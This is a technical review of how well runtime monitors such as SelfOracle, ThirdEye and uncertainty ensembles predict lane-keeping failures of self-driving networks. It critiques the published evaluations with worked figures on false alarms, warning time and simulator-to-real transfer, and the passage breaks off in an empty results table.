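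The experiment can't show whether ThirdEye's alarm was on too often, because Stocco and colleagues count false alarms only in sunny laps by the healthy DAVE-2. ThirdEye's measured precision would stay the same even if its alarm went off on every safe stretch of a mutant's drive, or in light fog that the car handled well. False alarms in light fog were SelfOracle's main problem in the 2020 study.

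The paper is inconsistent about where false alarms come from. Its definitions take them from the sunny drives, but its results section explains the low precision by saying that it was "measured in anomalous conditions". The numbers fit the definitions. ThirdEye's precision is 69% on the mutants, with about 11.5 failures per drive, and about 32% on the weather drives, with 2.3 failures per drive. Both imply about five false alarms per drive, as one would expect if the false alarms from a sunny lap counted against every drive in the group. If so, ThirdEye's precision is higher on the mutants mainly because they fail more often.

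The only sunny laps the paper describes were used to set the thresholds. If the false alarms were counted on these laps too, the monitor was tested on the same data used to set its sensitivity, and the experiment can't show how often it would raise false alarms on a new sunny day.

### The 2024 retest

Ruben Grewal, Tonella and Stocco reused the recordings from 2022 for *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They wanted to test two other kinds of monitor, and included SelfOracle and the best version of ThirdEye for comparison. The two older monitors scored as follows, again in percentages and averaged over one to three seconds:

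| Drives | ThirdEye precision | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye F3 | SelfOracle precision | SelfOracle recall | SelfOracle F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | 19 | 94 | 66 | 72 | 95 | 92 |
| Milder weather | 12 | 75 | 47 | 44 | 84 | 76 |
| Mutants | 43 | 95 | 84 | 65 | 57 | 57 |
| Average | 24 | 88 | 66 | 60 | 79 | 75 |

ThirdEye still predicted more failures on average, entirely because of the mutants. SelfOracle overtook it on F3 because SelfOracle's average precision rose from 31% to 60%, while ThirdEye's fell from 44% to 24%.

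The evaluation differed from the 2022 study in at least three ways.

The 2022 study used detection windows of 15 frames and treated each one as a second. But the recordings came from different computers, at different frame rates. At 10 frames a second, 15 frames last 1.5 seconds, so three windows in a row reach back 4.5 seconds instead of three. Grewal and colleagues calculated the real frame rate of each recording and matched the windows to it.

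In 2022, both monitors ran at a 5% false-alarm setting. In 2024, SelfOracle ran at 1% while ThirdEye stayed at 5%, so ThirdEye's threshold allowed five times as many false alarms in normal driving.

The retest has 265 failures and the earlier study has 349, although both cover the same 71 drives. Grewal and colleagues don't explain why 84 are missing. Some may have occurred too soon after a previous failure to leave room for the new windows.

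The new windows in the severe-weather drives can't be the whole reason the scores changed, though Grewal and colleagues attribute the change to them. ThirdEye's F3 on the milder-weather drives fell from 80% to 47% at an unchanged setting, and Grewal and colleagues write in their description of the method that they corrected the windows in every group.

### From 33 to 92 in severe weather

SelfOracle's F3 in severe weather rose from 33% to 92%, the largest change between the two studies. More than half of that rise probably comes from correcting a mistake in the 2022 table, where the precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of 68%, not 33%.

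An F3 score averaged over several conditions can be lower than the average precision and recall suggest, so a gap isn't proof of an error. But the table gives SelfOracle the same F3 scores with the maximum and with the mean (33, 32 and 33 at one, two and three seconds), even though the precision and recall differ between the two versions. A copying mistake is the most likely cause, although smaller mismatches occur elsewhere in the table.

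Raising the precision from 23% to 72%, as the stricter threshold would tend to do, lifts the F3 from 68% to 85%. Raising the recall from 87% to 95% then lifts it to 92%. A stricter threshold normally lowers recall, so the gain in recall must come from the new windows or the different set of failures.

The correction also raises SelfOracle's average F3 in the 2022 study from 57% to 69%, so ThirdEye still leads, but by 16 points instead of 28. In severe weather, the 142% improvement that Stocco and colleagues report falls to about 18%.

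### Choosing the settings after the results

Grewal and colleagues tried five false-alarm settings, from 5% down to 0.001%. For each monitor, they reported the setting with the highest F3 on the same failures used for the final results. An engineer couldn't choose a setting this way before a drive, because they would only have data from normal driving.

This kind of selection inflates the results of every method, especially those with more versions to choose from. SelfOracle and ThirdEye each had one version, while the new monitors had 63 and 30, and Grewal and colleagues selected the top three of each using the same evaluation data. A fairer test would choose the settings on one track and measure the results on another, or fix one setting for every monitor in advance. Grewal and colleagues report that their best monitor did well at all five settings, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice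 of setting, though the order of SelfOracle and ThirdEye might.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

The two new monitors measure how uncertain the steering angle is. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the images. They agree on familiar images, where the training data determine the answer, but extrapolate differently on unfamiliar ones.

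For *M* networks *f*₁, …, *f*_M, the ensemble's mean and variance for an image *x* are

*μ*(*x*) = (1/*M*) Σ *f*ₘ(*x*),

*σ*²(*x*) = (1/*M*) Σ (*f*ₘ(*x*) − *μ*(*x*))².

The monitor uses the variance as its score. Suppose five networks are given an image of a sunny road and output 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 on the simulator's steering scale from −1 to +1. The mean is 0.10 and the variance is 0.0002, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of about a third of a degree. In fog, the same networks might output −0.20, 0.00, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.45. The mean is still 0.10, so the combined steering angle looks normal. But the variance is 0.045, 225 times as large, and the typical disagreement is about five degrees.

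The main drawback of an ensemble is having to train *M* networks instead of one. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which applies ten-network ensembles to simulated car-bumper crashes, describes the method as having no settings of its own to tune.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Stocco and Tonella used in their retraining method, runs each image through a single network many times with random units switched off, so the outputs vary. Grewal and colleagues added a dropout layer between each pair of layers in DAVE-2 and tried seven dropout rates, from 5% to 35%, with 2 to 128 passes per image. Networks with dropout rates above 40% couldn't complete a lap. The best combination switched off 5% of the units and used 32 passes, and more passes didn't help.

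To build the ensembles, they trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles of between 2 and 120 members. This table gives the main results, averaged over the three groups of drives:

| Monitor | False-alarm setting | Precision | Recall | F3 | Recall 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 96% | 94% | 94% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.1% | 79% | 96% | 92% | 88% |
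| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 78% | 94% | 90% | 84% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 1% | 37% | 92% | 76% | 83% |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 60% | 79% | 75% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 24% | 88% | 66% | 82% |

The ensembles outperform ThirdEye and dropout mostly by raising fewer false alarms. All three kinds of monitor have a recall between 82% and 88% three seconds before a failure. Grewal and colleagues found that the ensembles' lead over both older monitors was statistically significant, but the difference between dropout and SelfOracle was not.

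The ensemble of 50 networks raised no false alarms in some groups, giving a precision of 100%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the false alarms again come only from sunny laps. Each lap has about 5,000 images, or a few hundred one-second windows, so a setting of 0.1% should produce less than one false alarm per lap. In severe weather, the gap between 42% precision for five networks and 100% for 50 may therefore come from only a handful of alarms. The experiment also can't show how often an ensemble would raise an alarm in light rain that the car could handle.

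### What an ensemble of healthy networks measures

On the mutants' drives, the five-network ensemble predicted 92% of the failures with a precision of 100%. None of the networks in the ensemble had a fault. Grewal and colleagues trained them all on normal data, kept only those that could drive several laps without failing, and used them to score recordings of drives in which a mutant had been steering. They still take results like these as evidence that uncertainty captures faults in the driving network.

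The ensemble therefore measured how much healthy networks disagree about the images from a faulty car's camera. Its score would have been the same if a different mutant had produced the same images. So in this test the ensemble was a black-box monitor like SelfOracle, even though its score comes from steering networks.

The ensemble was still much better than SelfOracle at this task. Both monitors probably react when the car drifts into an unusual position, but the ensemble measures whether that position makes the right steering angle unclear, while SelfOracle's autoencoder measures whether the image is hard to reconstruct. The ensemble's recall on the mutants fell from 100% one second before a failure to 96% at two seconds and 81% at three, as one would expect if it was detecting drift. SelfOracle's fell from 82% to 49% and 41%.

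In a real car, the result could be different. If a company trains its driving network on bad data, it will probably train the other members of the ensemble on the same data. An ensemble is good at revealing gaps in the training data, because its members' predictions differ there, but it is bad at revealing mistakes that all members share. If every steering label in the training set were three degrees too far to the right, every member would learn the same error, and their predictions would agree while the car steered off the road.

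A proper test would train five networks with the same fault, let one of them drive, and measure how much the five disagree. DeepCrime's procedure already trains each mutant 20 times, so this would need few extra resources. Another test would compare the healthy ensemble's average steering angle with the mutant's. This would detect steering errors directly, even on familiar images, but engineers would need an ensemble they trust more than the network that is driving. Grewal and colleagues report neither test.

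The same point applies to the ranking on mutants. ThirdEye analysed the mutants' own gradients, while the ensembles and SelfOracle had only the images from the mutants' drives. So the ensembles' F3 of 93%, against 84% for ThirdEye, doesn't show that uncertainty is a better way to examine the internals of a faulty network.

### Running costs

Stocco and colleagues had argued in 2022 that uncertainty methods might be too slow to use while driving. In the retest, the small ensembles were the fastest monitors. Grewal and colleagues timed each monitor on an ordinary eight-core processor without using the graphics card:

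| Monitor | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 ms |
| ThirdEye | about 260 ms |

The figure for ThirdEye is based on the report that it was 105 times slower than deep ensembles, taking the five-network ensemble as the reference. Its maps are slow to compute because each of the 20 noisy copies needs a forward and a backward pass. A new frame arrives every 77 to 100 milliseconds, so ThirdEye could handle only about one frame in three on this processor. A graphics card would probably close much of that gap because it can process the 20 copies together.

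Five copies of DAVE-2 take up only about 24 megabytes, and the processor can run them side by side. Five copies of a driving network hundreds of times larger would need far more memory and computation, while SelfOracle's autoencoder would need the same amount regardless of the driving network's size.

The new methods also used less memory. The ensemble of 50 needed 1.37 gigabytes and dropout 635 megabytes, compared with 7.3 gigabytes for ThirdEye and 27.6 for SelfOracle. An autoencoder of this kind shouldn't need nearly that much, so SelfOracle's figure is probably due to how the test program loaded the images.

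### Rerunning published monitors

Stocco and Tonella co-wrote the SelfOracle study, the ThirdEye study and the retest. They deserve credit for publishing a result in which ThirdEye did worse than its predecessor, but the comparison has not come from an independent team.

Monitors for neural networks can be difficult to rerun independently. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Gopinath and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the published results of two monitors, SelfChecker and DeepInfer, which predict when a classifier is wrong. They left out SelfOracle because it is specific to self-driving cars and had done poorly on other kinds of network, and they didn't test ThirdEye.

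SelfChecker reproduced its earlier results, with small differences, on the one network that came with it. DeepInfer matched its published results on two of four datasets. Some of its scripts contained hard-coded values, and others read in precomputed numbers. Neither tool ran on the other's type of data until Pinconschi and colleagues changed the code. One tool counted correct predictions as positives and the other counted incorrect ones, so their published detection rates weren't comparable.

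The lane-keeping studies have a milder form of the same problem, because the 2020 SelfOracle study counts false alarms in bad weather when calculating precision, and the two later studies apparently don't.

Pinconschi and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score from −1 to +1 that uses all four combinations of alarm or no alarm and failure or no failure. One of their results shows why the choice matters. On a network that was wrong about half the time, SelfChecker flagged every prediction as wrong, which gave it a recall of 100% and an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, of 67%, but a Matthews coefficient of zero.

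## What would these detection rates mean in ordinary driving?

A driver in sunny weather would hear roughly one false alarm a minute at the setting that gave SelfOracle its 77% recall. Stocco and Calzana report this rate as false alarms in 4.6% of safe windows, but a driver would notice how often the alarm sounds, how often it is right and how much time it leaves to react.

### Time between false alarms

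The average time between false alarms is the length of a window divided by the share of safe windows that trigger an alarm. SelfOracle's windows last about three seconds. At the 5% setting, the measured share was 4.6%, so a false alarm would occur about every 65 seconds (3 / 0.046). At the 1% setting, the share was 0.2%, so one would occur about every 25 minutes (3 / 0.002 seconds). Someone who commutes half an hour each way, five days a week, would hear about 280 false alarms a week at the first setting and 12 at the second.

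The later studies use one-second windows, so the same percentage produces three times as many alarms. They don't report how often each monitor sounded in sunshine, so the last three rows of this table use the rate that the designers aimed for:

| Monitor and setting | Window | Share of safe windows with an alarm | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, 5% | 3 s | 4.6% (measured) | 65 seconds |
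| SelfOracle, 1% | 3 s | 0.2% (measured) | 25 minutes |
| ThirdEye, 5% | 1 s | 5% (intended) | 20 seconds |
| Dropout, 1% | 1 s | 1% (intended) | 100 seconds |
| Ensemble, 0.1% | 1 s | 0.1% (intended) | 17 minutes |

Alarms tend to cluster on awkward stretches of road, so a driver would probably hear fewer but longer ones than you would expect from the last three rows.

At the 5% setting, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised 1,027 false alarms in 14 to 18 hours of driving in bad weather. That is also about one a minute, but each alarm lasted longer. The dropped windows in the published counts imply that the alarm was on in about 8,620 safe windows. If so, the average false alarm lasted eight windows, or 25 seconds.

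The ensemble of 50 networks raised no false alarms on some sunny laps, but a lap is too short to show that the false alarm rate is low. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 0.75% of one-second windows, about once every two minutes, still has a 5% chance of raising none in a 400-window lap (0.9925⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 50 minutes of driving without a false alarm.

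### When failures are rare

In SelfOracle's weather drives, about one scored window in 32 came just before a failure. Nobody would ride in a car that failed that often. If a share *p* of all windows precedes a failure, and the monitor has recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, then

precision = *Rp* / (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*)).

If one window in 10,000 preceded a failure, there would be one failure every 8.3 hours, or every 250 miles at 30 miles per hour. Over those 10,000 windows, SelfOracle at the 5% setting would predict 0.77 failures on average and raise 9,999 × 0.046 = 460 false alarms. Its precision would be 0.77 / 460.8, or 0.17%, so about one alarm in 600 would be correct.

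| Failures | Precision, 5% setting | False alarms per predicted failure | Precision, 1% setting | False alarms per predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 windows (every 2.5 miles) | 14% | 6 | 74% | 0.4 |
| One in 10,000 (every 250 miles) | 0.17% | 600 | 2.7% | 36 |
| One in 1,000,000 (every 25,000 miles) | 0.002% | 60,000 | 0.03% | 3,600 |

With a fixed monitor, every improvement to the driving network lowers the monitor's precision, as SelfOracle's results with Chauffeur already suggested.

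The table assumes that failures are spread evenly over all driving. This is unfair to SelfOracle, because the car fails mostly in bad weather, which is when the monitor reacts. Suppose instead that a car drives 99 hours in sunshine without failing and one hour in weather like that of the experiment. At the 5% setting, the hour of bad weather would bring about 25 correct alarms and 64 false ones, and the sunny hours would add about 5,500 false ones. Precision over the 100 hours would be 0.5%, or 6% at the 1% setting. Precision is much higher within the bad hour, but the driver can see the bad weather too, so the warning adds little unless the driver isn't watching the road.

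### An alarm that never stops

An alarm that is always on has a recall of 100%, and its precision is *p*, the share of scored windows that precede a failure. Putting these into the formula for the F3 score gives

F3 = 10*p* / (9*p* + 1).

If one scored window in five precedes a failure, a monitor that raises an alarm on every window, and so gives no information, has an F3 score of 2 / 2.8, or 71%. An F3 score therefore means little without this baseline.

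Stocco and Calzana report 526 windows before failures and 16,242 safe ones, so *p*, the share of windows that precede a failure, is 3.1%, and an alarm that never stops would have an F3 of 24%. With every window counted, the variational autoencoder at the 5% setting has a precision of about 4.5% and an F3 of 29%, only five points better than that baseline.

The researchers counted a run of false alarms as one, and under that scoring the always-on alarm scores best. They labelled windows as safe only in the unbroken stretch before a scored failure or between the last failure and the end of a drive. With 526 scored failures and 63 drives in altered weather, there are at most 589 such stretches, so the always-on alarm would get at most 589 false positives.

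| Way of counting | Always-on precision | Always-on F3 | SelfOracle precision | SelfOracle F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every window | 3.1% | 24% | 4.5% | 29% |
| Each run of false alarms once | at least 47% | at least 90% | 28% | 66% |

The always-on alarm would also score higher on F1, the combination of precision and recall that the paper reports. It would get at least 64%, against 41% for the variational autoencoder. A reader who looked only at precision and recall would therefore pick the useless monitor. The false positive rate would reveal the problem, because it is 100% for an always-on alarm.

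The baseline for the later studies is harder to work out. Stocco and colleagues publish percentages without the number of windows used to calculate them, and according to the README for their code, *ASE 2022*, they share the driving recordings on request. The retest, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, also gives precision and recall without counts.

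The retest's percentages put an upper limit on how well an always-on alarm could have scored. In the severe-weather drives, dropout with 64 passes predicted every failure one second ahead, with a precision of 19%. An always-on alarm would predict the same failures and raise at least as many false alarms, so its precision could be at most about 19% and its F3 at most about 70%. ThirdEye's F3 was 65% on those drives, also one second ahead, so the published figures alone don't prove that it beat an always-on alarm.

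It very probably did, though, since the false alarms come from sunny laps of a few hundred windows each, and the weather drives had only two or three failures each. An always-on alarm that raised about 200 false alarms per drive would have a precision of about 1% and an F3 of about 10%. Each paper could resolve this by reporting the counts.

### Is three seconds enough?

Stocco and colleagues consider a warning three seconds ahead sufficient to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour, and the retest repeats this claim. They also cite studies of automatic seat belts, which treat half a second to three seconds as enough time to tighten the belt before a crash, but tightening a belt takes much less time than stopping a car.

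A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop, where *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the deceleration. The table assumes an attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, and round figures for braking: 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, 4 on a wet one and 2 on snow.

| Speed | Distance covered in 3 seconds | To stop, dry | To stop, wet | To stop, snow |
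|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 40 m | 33 m (2.5 s of warning) | 43 m (3.2 s) | 65 m (4.9 s) |
| 70 mph | 94 m | 117 m (3.7 s) | 169 m (5.4 s) | 292 m (9.3 s) |

At 30 miles per hour on a dry road, three seconds is enough time to stop, with about seven metres to spare. But many of the failures in these studies happened in simulated rain and snow, where the driver would need longer. At motorway speed, three seconds isn't enough even on a dry road. A driver who takes one second longer to react needs another 13 metres to stop at 30 miles per hour and another 31 metres at 70.

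The usable warning may also be shorter than three seconds, because ThirdEye scores a window only after collecting all its frames. If the three one-second windows lie back to back before the failure, the earliest ends two seconds before it, when a car at 30 miles per hour has only 27 metres left. SelfOracle's original test left a longer gap of 50 frames, or about four to five seconds, between the end of the window and the failure. At 70 miles per hour that is roughly 120 to 155 metres, enough to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one. The longer lead of six seconds would be enough on a wet road, but it came from tracks on which the weather changed slowly.

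These figures are pessimistic for a driver who is already watching the road, since keeping a car in its lane often takes only a turn of the wheel. Such a driver could probably act on a three-second warning at either speed. An automatic stop is harder, because something still has to steer while the car brakes, and the monitor doesn't produce a steering angle. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car that brakes in a straight line from 30 miles per hour on a dry road stops in 13 metres and drifts about 1.6 metres towards the outside of the bend.

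### What a recording leaves out

Stocco and Calzana scored recordings so that they could compare SelfOracle fairly with DeepRoad, which was too slow to run during a drive. With recordings, every monitor receives the same frames, and because nobody intervenes, the researchers can see whether a failure followed each alarm.

In a working car, the first alarm would affect all later alarms and failures. The recordings also continue after each crash, whereas an actual drive would end at the first crash or successful handover. The 526 scored failures therefore do not represent 526 separate opportunities to prevent a failure.

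Recordings also can't show how much of the drive the monitor would hand over to a person. If a driver took over for ten seconds at each false alarm, and false alarms came once every 65 seconds of automatic driving, the driver would steer for 10 of every 75 seconds, or 13% of the time, in good weather. In the experiment's bad weather, a driver who kept control for as long as the alarm was on would have steered through about half of the safe windows. If the alarm were always on, a person would drive the whole way. A useful test would report both how many failures the handovers prevented and how much of the drive the person had to do.

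This test is possible in a simulator, unlike on a road, because the researchers could save the state of the simulation whenever the alarm sounds, then run it twice from that point, once with a handover and once without. If the car crashes only without the handover, the alarm prevented a failure. If it crashes in neither run, the alarm was false, and if it crashes in both, the warning came too late. The SelfOracle paper (2019), the ThirdEye paper (2022) and the retest (2024) all listed interventions in the simulator as future work. In DeepGuard, Hussain and colleagues connected the alarm to the brakes, but they did not do a matched run for each alarm.

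### Is a false alarm only an annoyance?

The researchers favour recall partly because they see false alarms as a minor problem. Stocco and colleagues write that a false alarm "causes annoyance to the human driver", and Stocco and Calzana describe false alarms as uncomfortable but not dangerous. Stocco and Tonella write that recall must be very close to 100% in safety-critical settings, and that monitors achieve this only with many false alarms.

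The F3 score turns this preference into a number. Written with counts instead of percentages, it is

F3 = 10*TP* / (10*TP* + 9*FN* + *FP*),

where *TP* is the number of predicted failures, *FN* the number of missed ones and *FP* the number of false alarms. One missed failure therefore counts as much as nine false alarms. None of the papers justifies the nine, and it is hard to defend from either side. If a miss can be fatal, nine annoyances are far too cheap a price for it. But at SelfOracle's 5% setting, nine false alarms arrive in about ten minutes of sunny driving, and the car may go for hours or years without a failure.

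Given the earlier arithmetic, the argument for recall is still fairly strong on its own terms. With one failure every 250 miles, SelfOracle would raise about 600 false alarms for each failure it predicted, spread over about 11 hours. Most people would probably put up with that to avoid driving off the road. With one failure every 25,000 miles, it would raise 60,000 false alarms for each failure it predicted, and it is less obvious that people would accept that many.

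All of this assumes that the driver reacts to the 600th alarm as quickly as to the first, which is doubtful. People tend to respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that has usually been wrong, which human-factors researchers call the "cry-wolf effect". Nobody knows how strong the effect would be here, because the SelfOracle, ThirdEye and ensemble experiments had no drivers, and the papers cite no driver study for their claims about annoyance and discomfort. Drivers might forgive an alarm more easily in heavy rain, where they can see the reason for it, than on an empty road in sunshine.

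Which setting is safer depends on how much false alarms reduce drivers' responses to warnings. A warning prevents a failure only if the monitor predicts the failure and the driver responds, so the share prevented is at most recall multiplied by the response rate. SelfOracle's recall was 77.0% at the 5% setting and 55.9% at the 1% setting. If drivers who hear a false alarm every minute respond less than 73% (55.9 / 77.0) as often as drivers who hear one every 25 minutes, the stricter setting can prevent more failures. For example, response rates of 50% at the 5% setting and 90% at the 1% setting would prevent at most 39% and 50% of failures, respectively.

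An automatic response doesn't rely on an attentive driver, but it makes false alarms more than an annoyance. If the car brakes to a stop at every alarm, as DeepGuard does at its highest error level, each false alarm becomes an unexplained stop in a live traffic lane. A car that did this once a minute could not be used on a motorway.

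## Do the results hold outside the Udacity simulator?

Researchers have rarely run SelfOracle outside the Udacity simulator, and the two main studies of ThirdEye used only that simulator. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Some studies compare how networks drive in different simulators and on a small real car. Others try to predict failures in simulated city traffic or in production cars. Together, these studies suggest that many failures seen in one setting also occur in others, but a monitor would probably raise more false alarms on a real car than in a simulator.

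### Monitors on the small car

At least two groups have tried SelfOracle's method on a small physical vehicle. One of them, Mao and colleagues, used a Donkey Car but didn't measure what share of failures an alarm would have predicted.

Ayerdi and colleagues (2025) used SelfOracle as a baseline for their monitor, MarMot, which they tested both in simulation and on a small physical vehicle. MarMot alters the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, then checks for that effect. Mirroring the image, for example, should flip the sign of the steering angle but not change its size. A network that outputs 0.20 for a frame and −0.05 for its mirror image must be wrong about at least one of them, since the sizes differ by 0.15, or almost four degrees.

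This check needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but unlike a reconstruction error, it can reveal some faults of a badly trained network. It would miss a fault that affects left and right equally, such as steering too little in every bend.

Stocco and Tonella have also published two studies with the small car, but those studies run neither SelfOracle nor ThirdEye.

### The same tests on the car and in its simulator

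In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch twice, once on 30 laps of manual driving in the Donkey Car simulator and once on 30 laps with the real car. Each of the six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track. To make them fail, the researchers corrupted the camera images in 19 ways as the networks drove, each at five strengths. They tested all 285 combinations of network, corruption and strength for one lap in the simulator and one on the real track.

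| Type of alteration | Settings | Clean laps in the simulator | Clean laps on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The real car failed only slightly more often, but its failures were worse. It left the track and couldn't get back in 191 settings, against 152 in the simulator. The researchers also scored each lap from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for a car that leaves the track for good in the first section. The two scores were the same in 165 settings (58%), worse on the real car in 76 and worse in the simulator in 44. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because fog, frost, snow and rain stopped nearly every network in both places.

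An autoencoder's reconstruction error rises when brightness changes. Many brightness changes were harmless in the simulator, but such changes usually caused a failure on the real car, so some alarms that count as false in simulation would be correct there. An autoencoder monitor could also miss failures caused by blur. The real car failed in 62 of the 75 blur settings, but blur removes detail, so an autoencoder may reconstruct a blurred frame as accurately as a sharp one.

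The study also tested an attack that adds a calculated pattern to every image to push the steering to one side. Under this attack, Chauffeur completed only 4 of 12 laps in the simulator but all 12 on the real car. Across the three networks, the real car never did worse than the simulated one. Stocco and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety and noise of real images. The attack exploits the network's sensitivity to small pixel changes, which ThirdEye's maps also measure. ThirdEye's scores may therefore behave differently on real images, though nobody has checked this on the small car.

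### Uncertainty on the small car

Dropout uncertainty is the only signal in *Mind the Gap!* that resembles a monitor. In normal driving, it was higher on the physical car than in the simulator for all three networks, although the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. An alarm threshold set in the simulator would therefore be too low for at least some networks on the real car, and engineers would have to set it again using data from real drives.

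The researchers used this uncertainty to decide which tests to repeat on the real track. The physical car failed in 25 of the 86 settings in which the simulated car had completed its lap. The 42 settings with above-median uncertainty in simulation included 21 of these 25 failures. A random choice of 42 would have included about 12.

The result is useful, but most of it comes from DAVE-2, for which 14 of the 18 selected tests ended in failure, compared with one of nine for Epoch. The method also ranks whole laps after they finish, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty would have risen seconds before the car left the track.

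The physical car also followed a different path. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two environments, but the real car drove less smoothly and made sharper corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisy images and the delay between the network's output and the wheels' movement caused this. Friction and battery voltage can also affect the real car. A monitor that scores camera images can't detect a slow servo or a weak battery until the car has moved to an unusual position.

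### Steering errors in the last three seconds

A monitor can only give a useful warning if something measurable goes wrong before the car leaves the road. Ul Haq and colleagues raised doubts about this when they compared offline and online testing, because a network's average steering error was often acceptable in scenarios where the car went out of bounds. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the comparison on Donkey Car in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023). They suspected that averaging over a whole scenario had hidden a few seconds of large steering errors before each failure.

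They therefore measured the error only in the 63 frames, or three seconds, before each failure. Nobody had recorded the correct steering for those frames, so for each one they found the most similar image in the training data from the same part of the track and used the human driver's steering for that image. They counted a stretch as wrong if the average error reached 0.1 on the steering scale, or 2.5 degrees. They tested Chauffeur and a network called Autumn, on 18 failures and 18 safe stretches each, in the simulator and on the real car.

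| Network and environment | Failures with a large steering error | Safe stretches with a large steering error |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulator | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Chauffeur, simulator | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Autumn, real car | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Chauffeur, real car | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

One row of the published table gives 16 of 18 for Chauffeur's failures on the real car, but the text and the table's totals are consistent with 18 of 18. When the researchers instead averaged the error over whole scenarios, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, they found a large error in only 7 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

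So the steering usually goes wrong in the last three seconds, on the real car as well as in the simulator. This is encouraging for monitors that can detect wrong steering, which SelfOracle can't do directly.

The last column is less encouraging, because large errors in safe driving rose from 0 of 36 stretches in the simulator to 9 of 36 on the real car. In one stretch, the human driver was correcting the car's path after a bend taken at speed, while the network steered straight ahead. In another, the network turned fully right where the human had turned only moderately. The car stayed on the track both times. A monitor that compared the network's steering with a human's would have raised a false alarm each time, which its designers wouldn't have expected from the simulator results.

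These numbers are small because the safe stretches for each network come from a single lap. The test also places its three-second window according to where each failure occurred, which a monitor can't do. All the failures happened on corrupted images, while all the safe stretches had clean ones. Like most of the Udacity experiments since 2020, the test contains no mild corruption that the car survived, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms such conditions would cause.

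### Do failures in Udacity recur in another simulator?

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola and colleagues asked how well failures in the Udacity and BeamNG simulators predict failures in the Donkey Car simulator. BeamNG has more detailed physics, and the car's body can deform. They trained each driving network on images from all three simulators. A search program then generated 10,260 tests on roads of different shapes, and they grouped the tests by the number of bends in the road and the sharpness of its curves. For each group, they calculated the share of tests in which the car left its lane, then correlated these shares between simulators.

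| Network | Udacity | BeamNG | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.58 means failure rates in Udacity account for about a third of the variation in failure rates in the Donkey Car simulator (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Udacity was the weaker predictor for all three networks. When the researchers used an image generator to make the simulated pictures look real, DAVE-2's correlations fell to 0.38 for Udacity, 0.39 for BeamNG and 0.46 for the combination.

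The combination multiplies the failure rates from the two simulators, so a group of roads counts as dangerous only if the car fails in both. On one group of roads with three bends, for example, DAVE-2 failed in Udacity but drove safely in BeamNG, so the product was zero. The car did drive safely on those roads in the Donkey Car simulator.

Some of the failures that SelfOracle and ThirdEye predicted were therefore probably peculiar to Udacity. We can't tell from this whether the monitors would do better or worse elsewhere, because Biagiola and colleagues measured only the driving. Their failures also came from changing the shape of the road in good weather, whereas the monitor studies changed the weather or the network on three fixed tracks. An autoencoder would probably have trouble detecting an unfamiliar bend made of familiar asphalt and grass. ThirdEye might do better, since a hard bend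 could change which pixels influence the steering.

Researchers could test directly whether the results hold in other simulators by running the same monitor and network on the same roads in three simulators and checking whether the monitor's recall and false alarms stay the same. That test would still cover only simulators, and the Donkey Car simulator matched the severity of the real car's failures in only 58% of settings.

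### SelfOracle in city traffic

SelfOracle has also run in CARLA, an open-source simulator with city streets, traffic and pedestrians. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool meant to find collisions efficiently by reusing drives in which nothing went wrong. Foresee searches a finished drive for near misses, cuts out a few seconds around each one, and replays the clip with small changes to the other road users.

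To find near misses, Foresee uses positions, speeds and turning rates to project the paths of the car and of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. It rates a moment as risky if the paths cross or nearly cross. For comparison, the researchers replaced this part with SelfOracle's variational autoencoder, which they trained on images from the same simulated town. They averaged its reconstruction errors over each short segment of the route and replayed the segments with the highest averages. A third version chose segments at random.

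The driving networks were InterFuser and Transfuser, which combine camera images with laser distance measurements. With ten-second clips and up to four clips per drive, the three versions found these numbers of collisions, averaged over three repetitions:

| Driving network | Random choice | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
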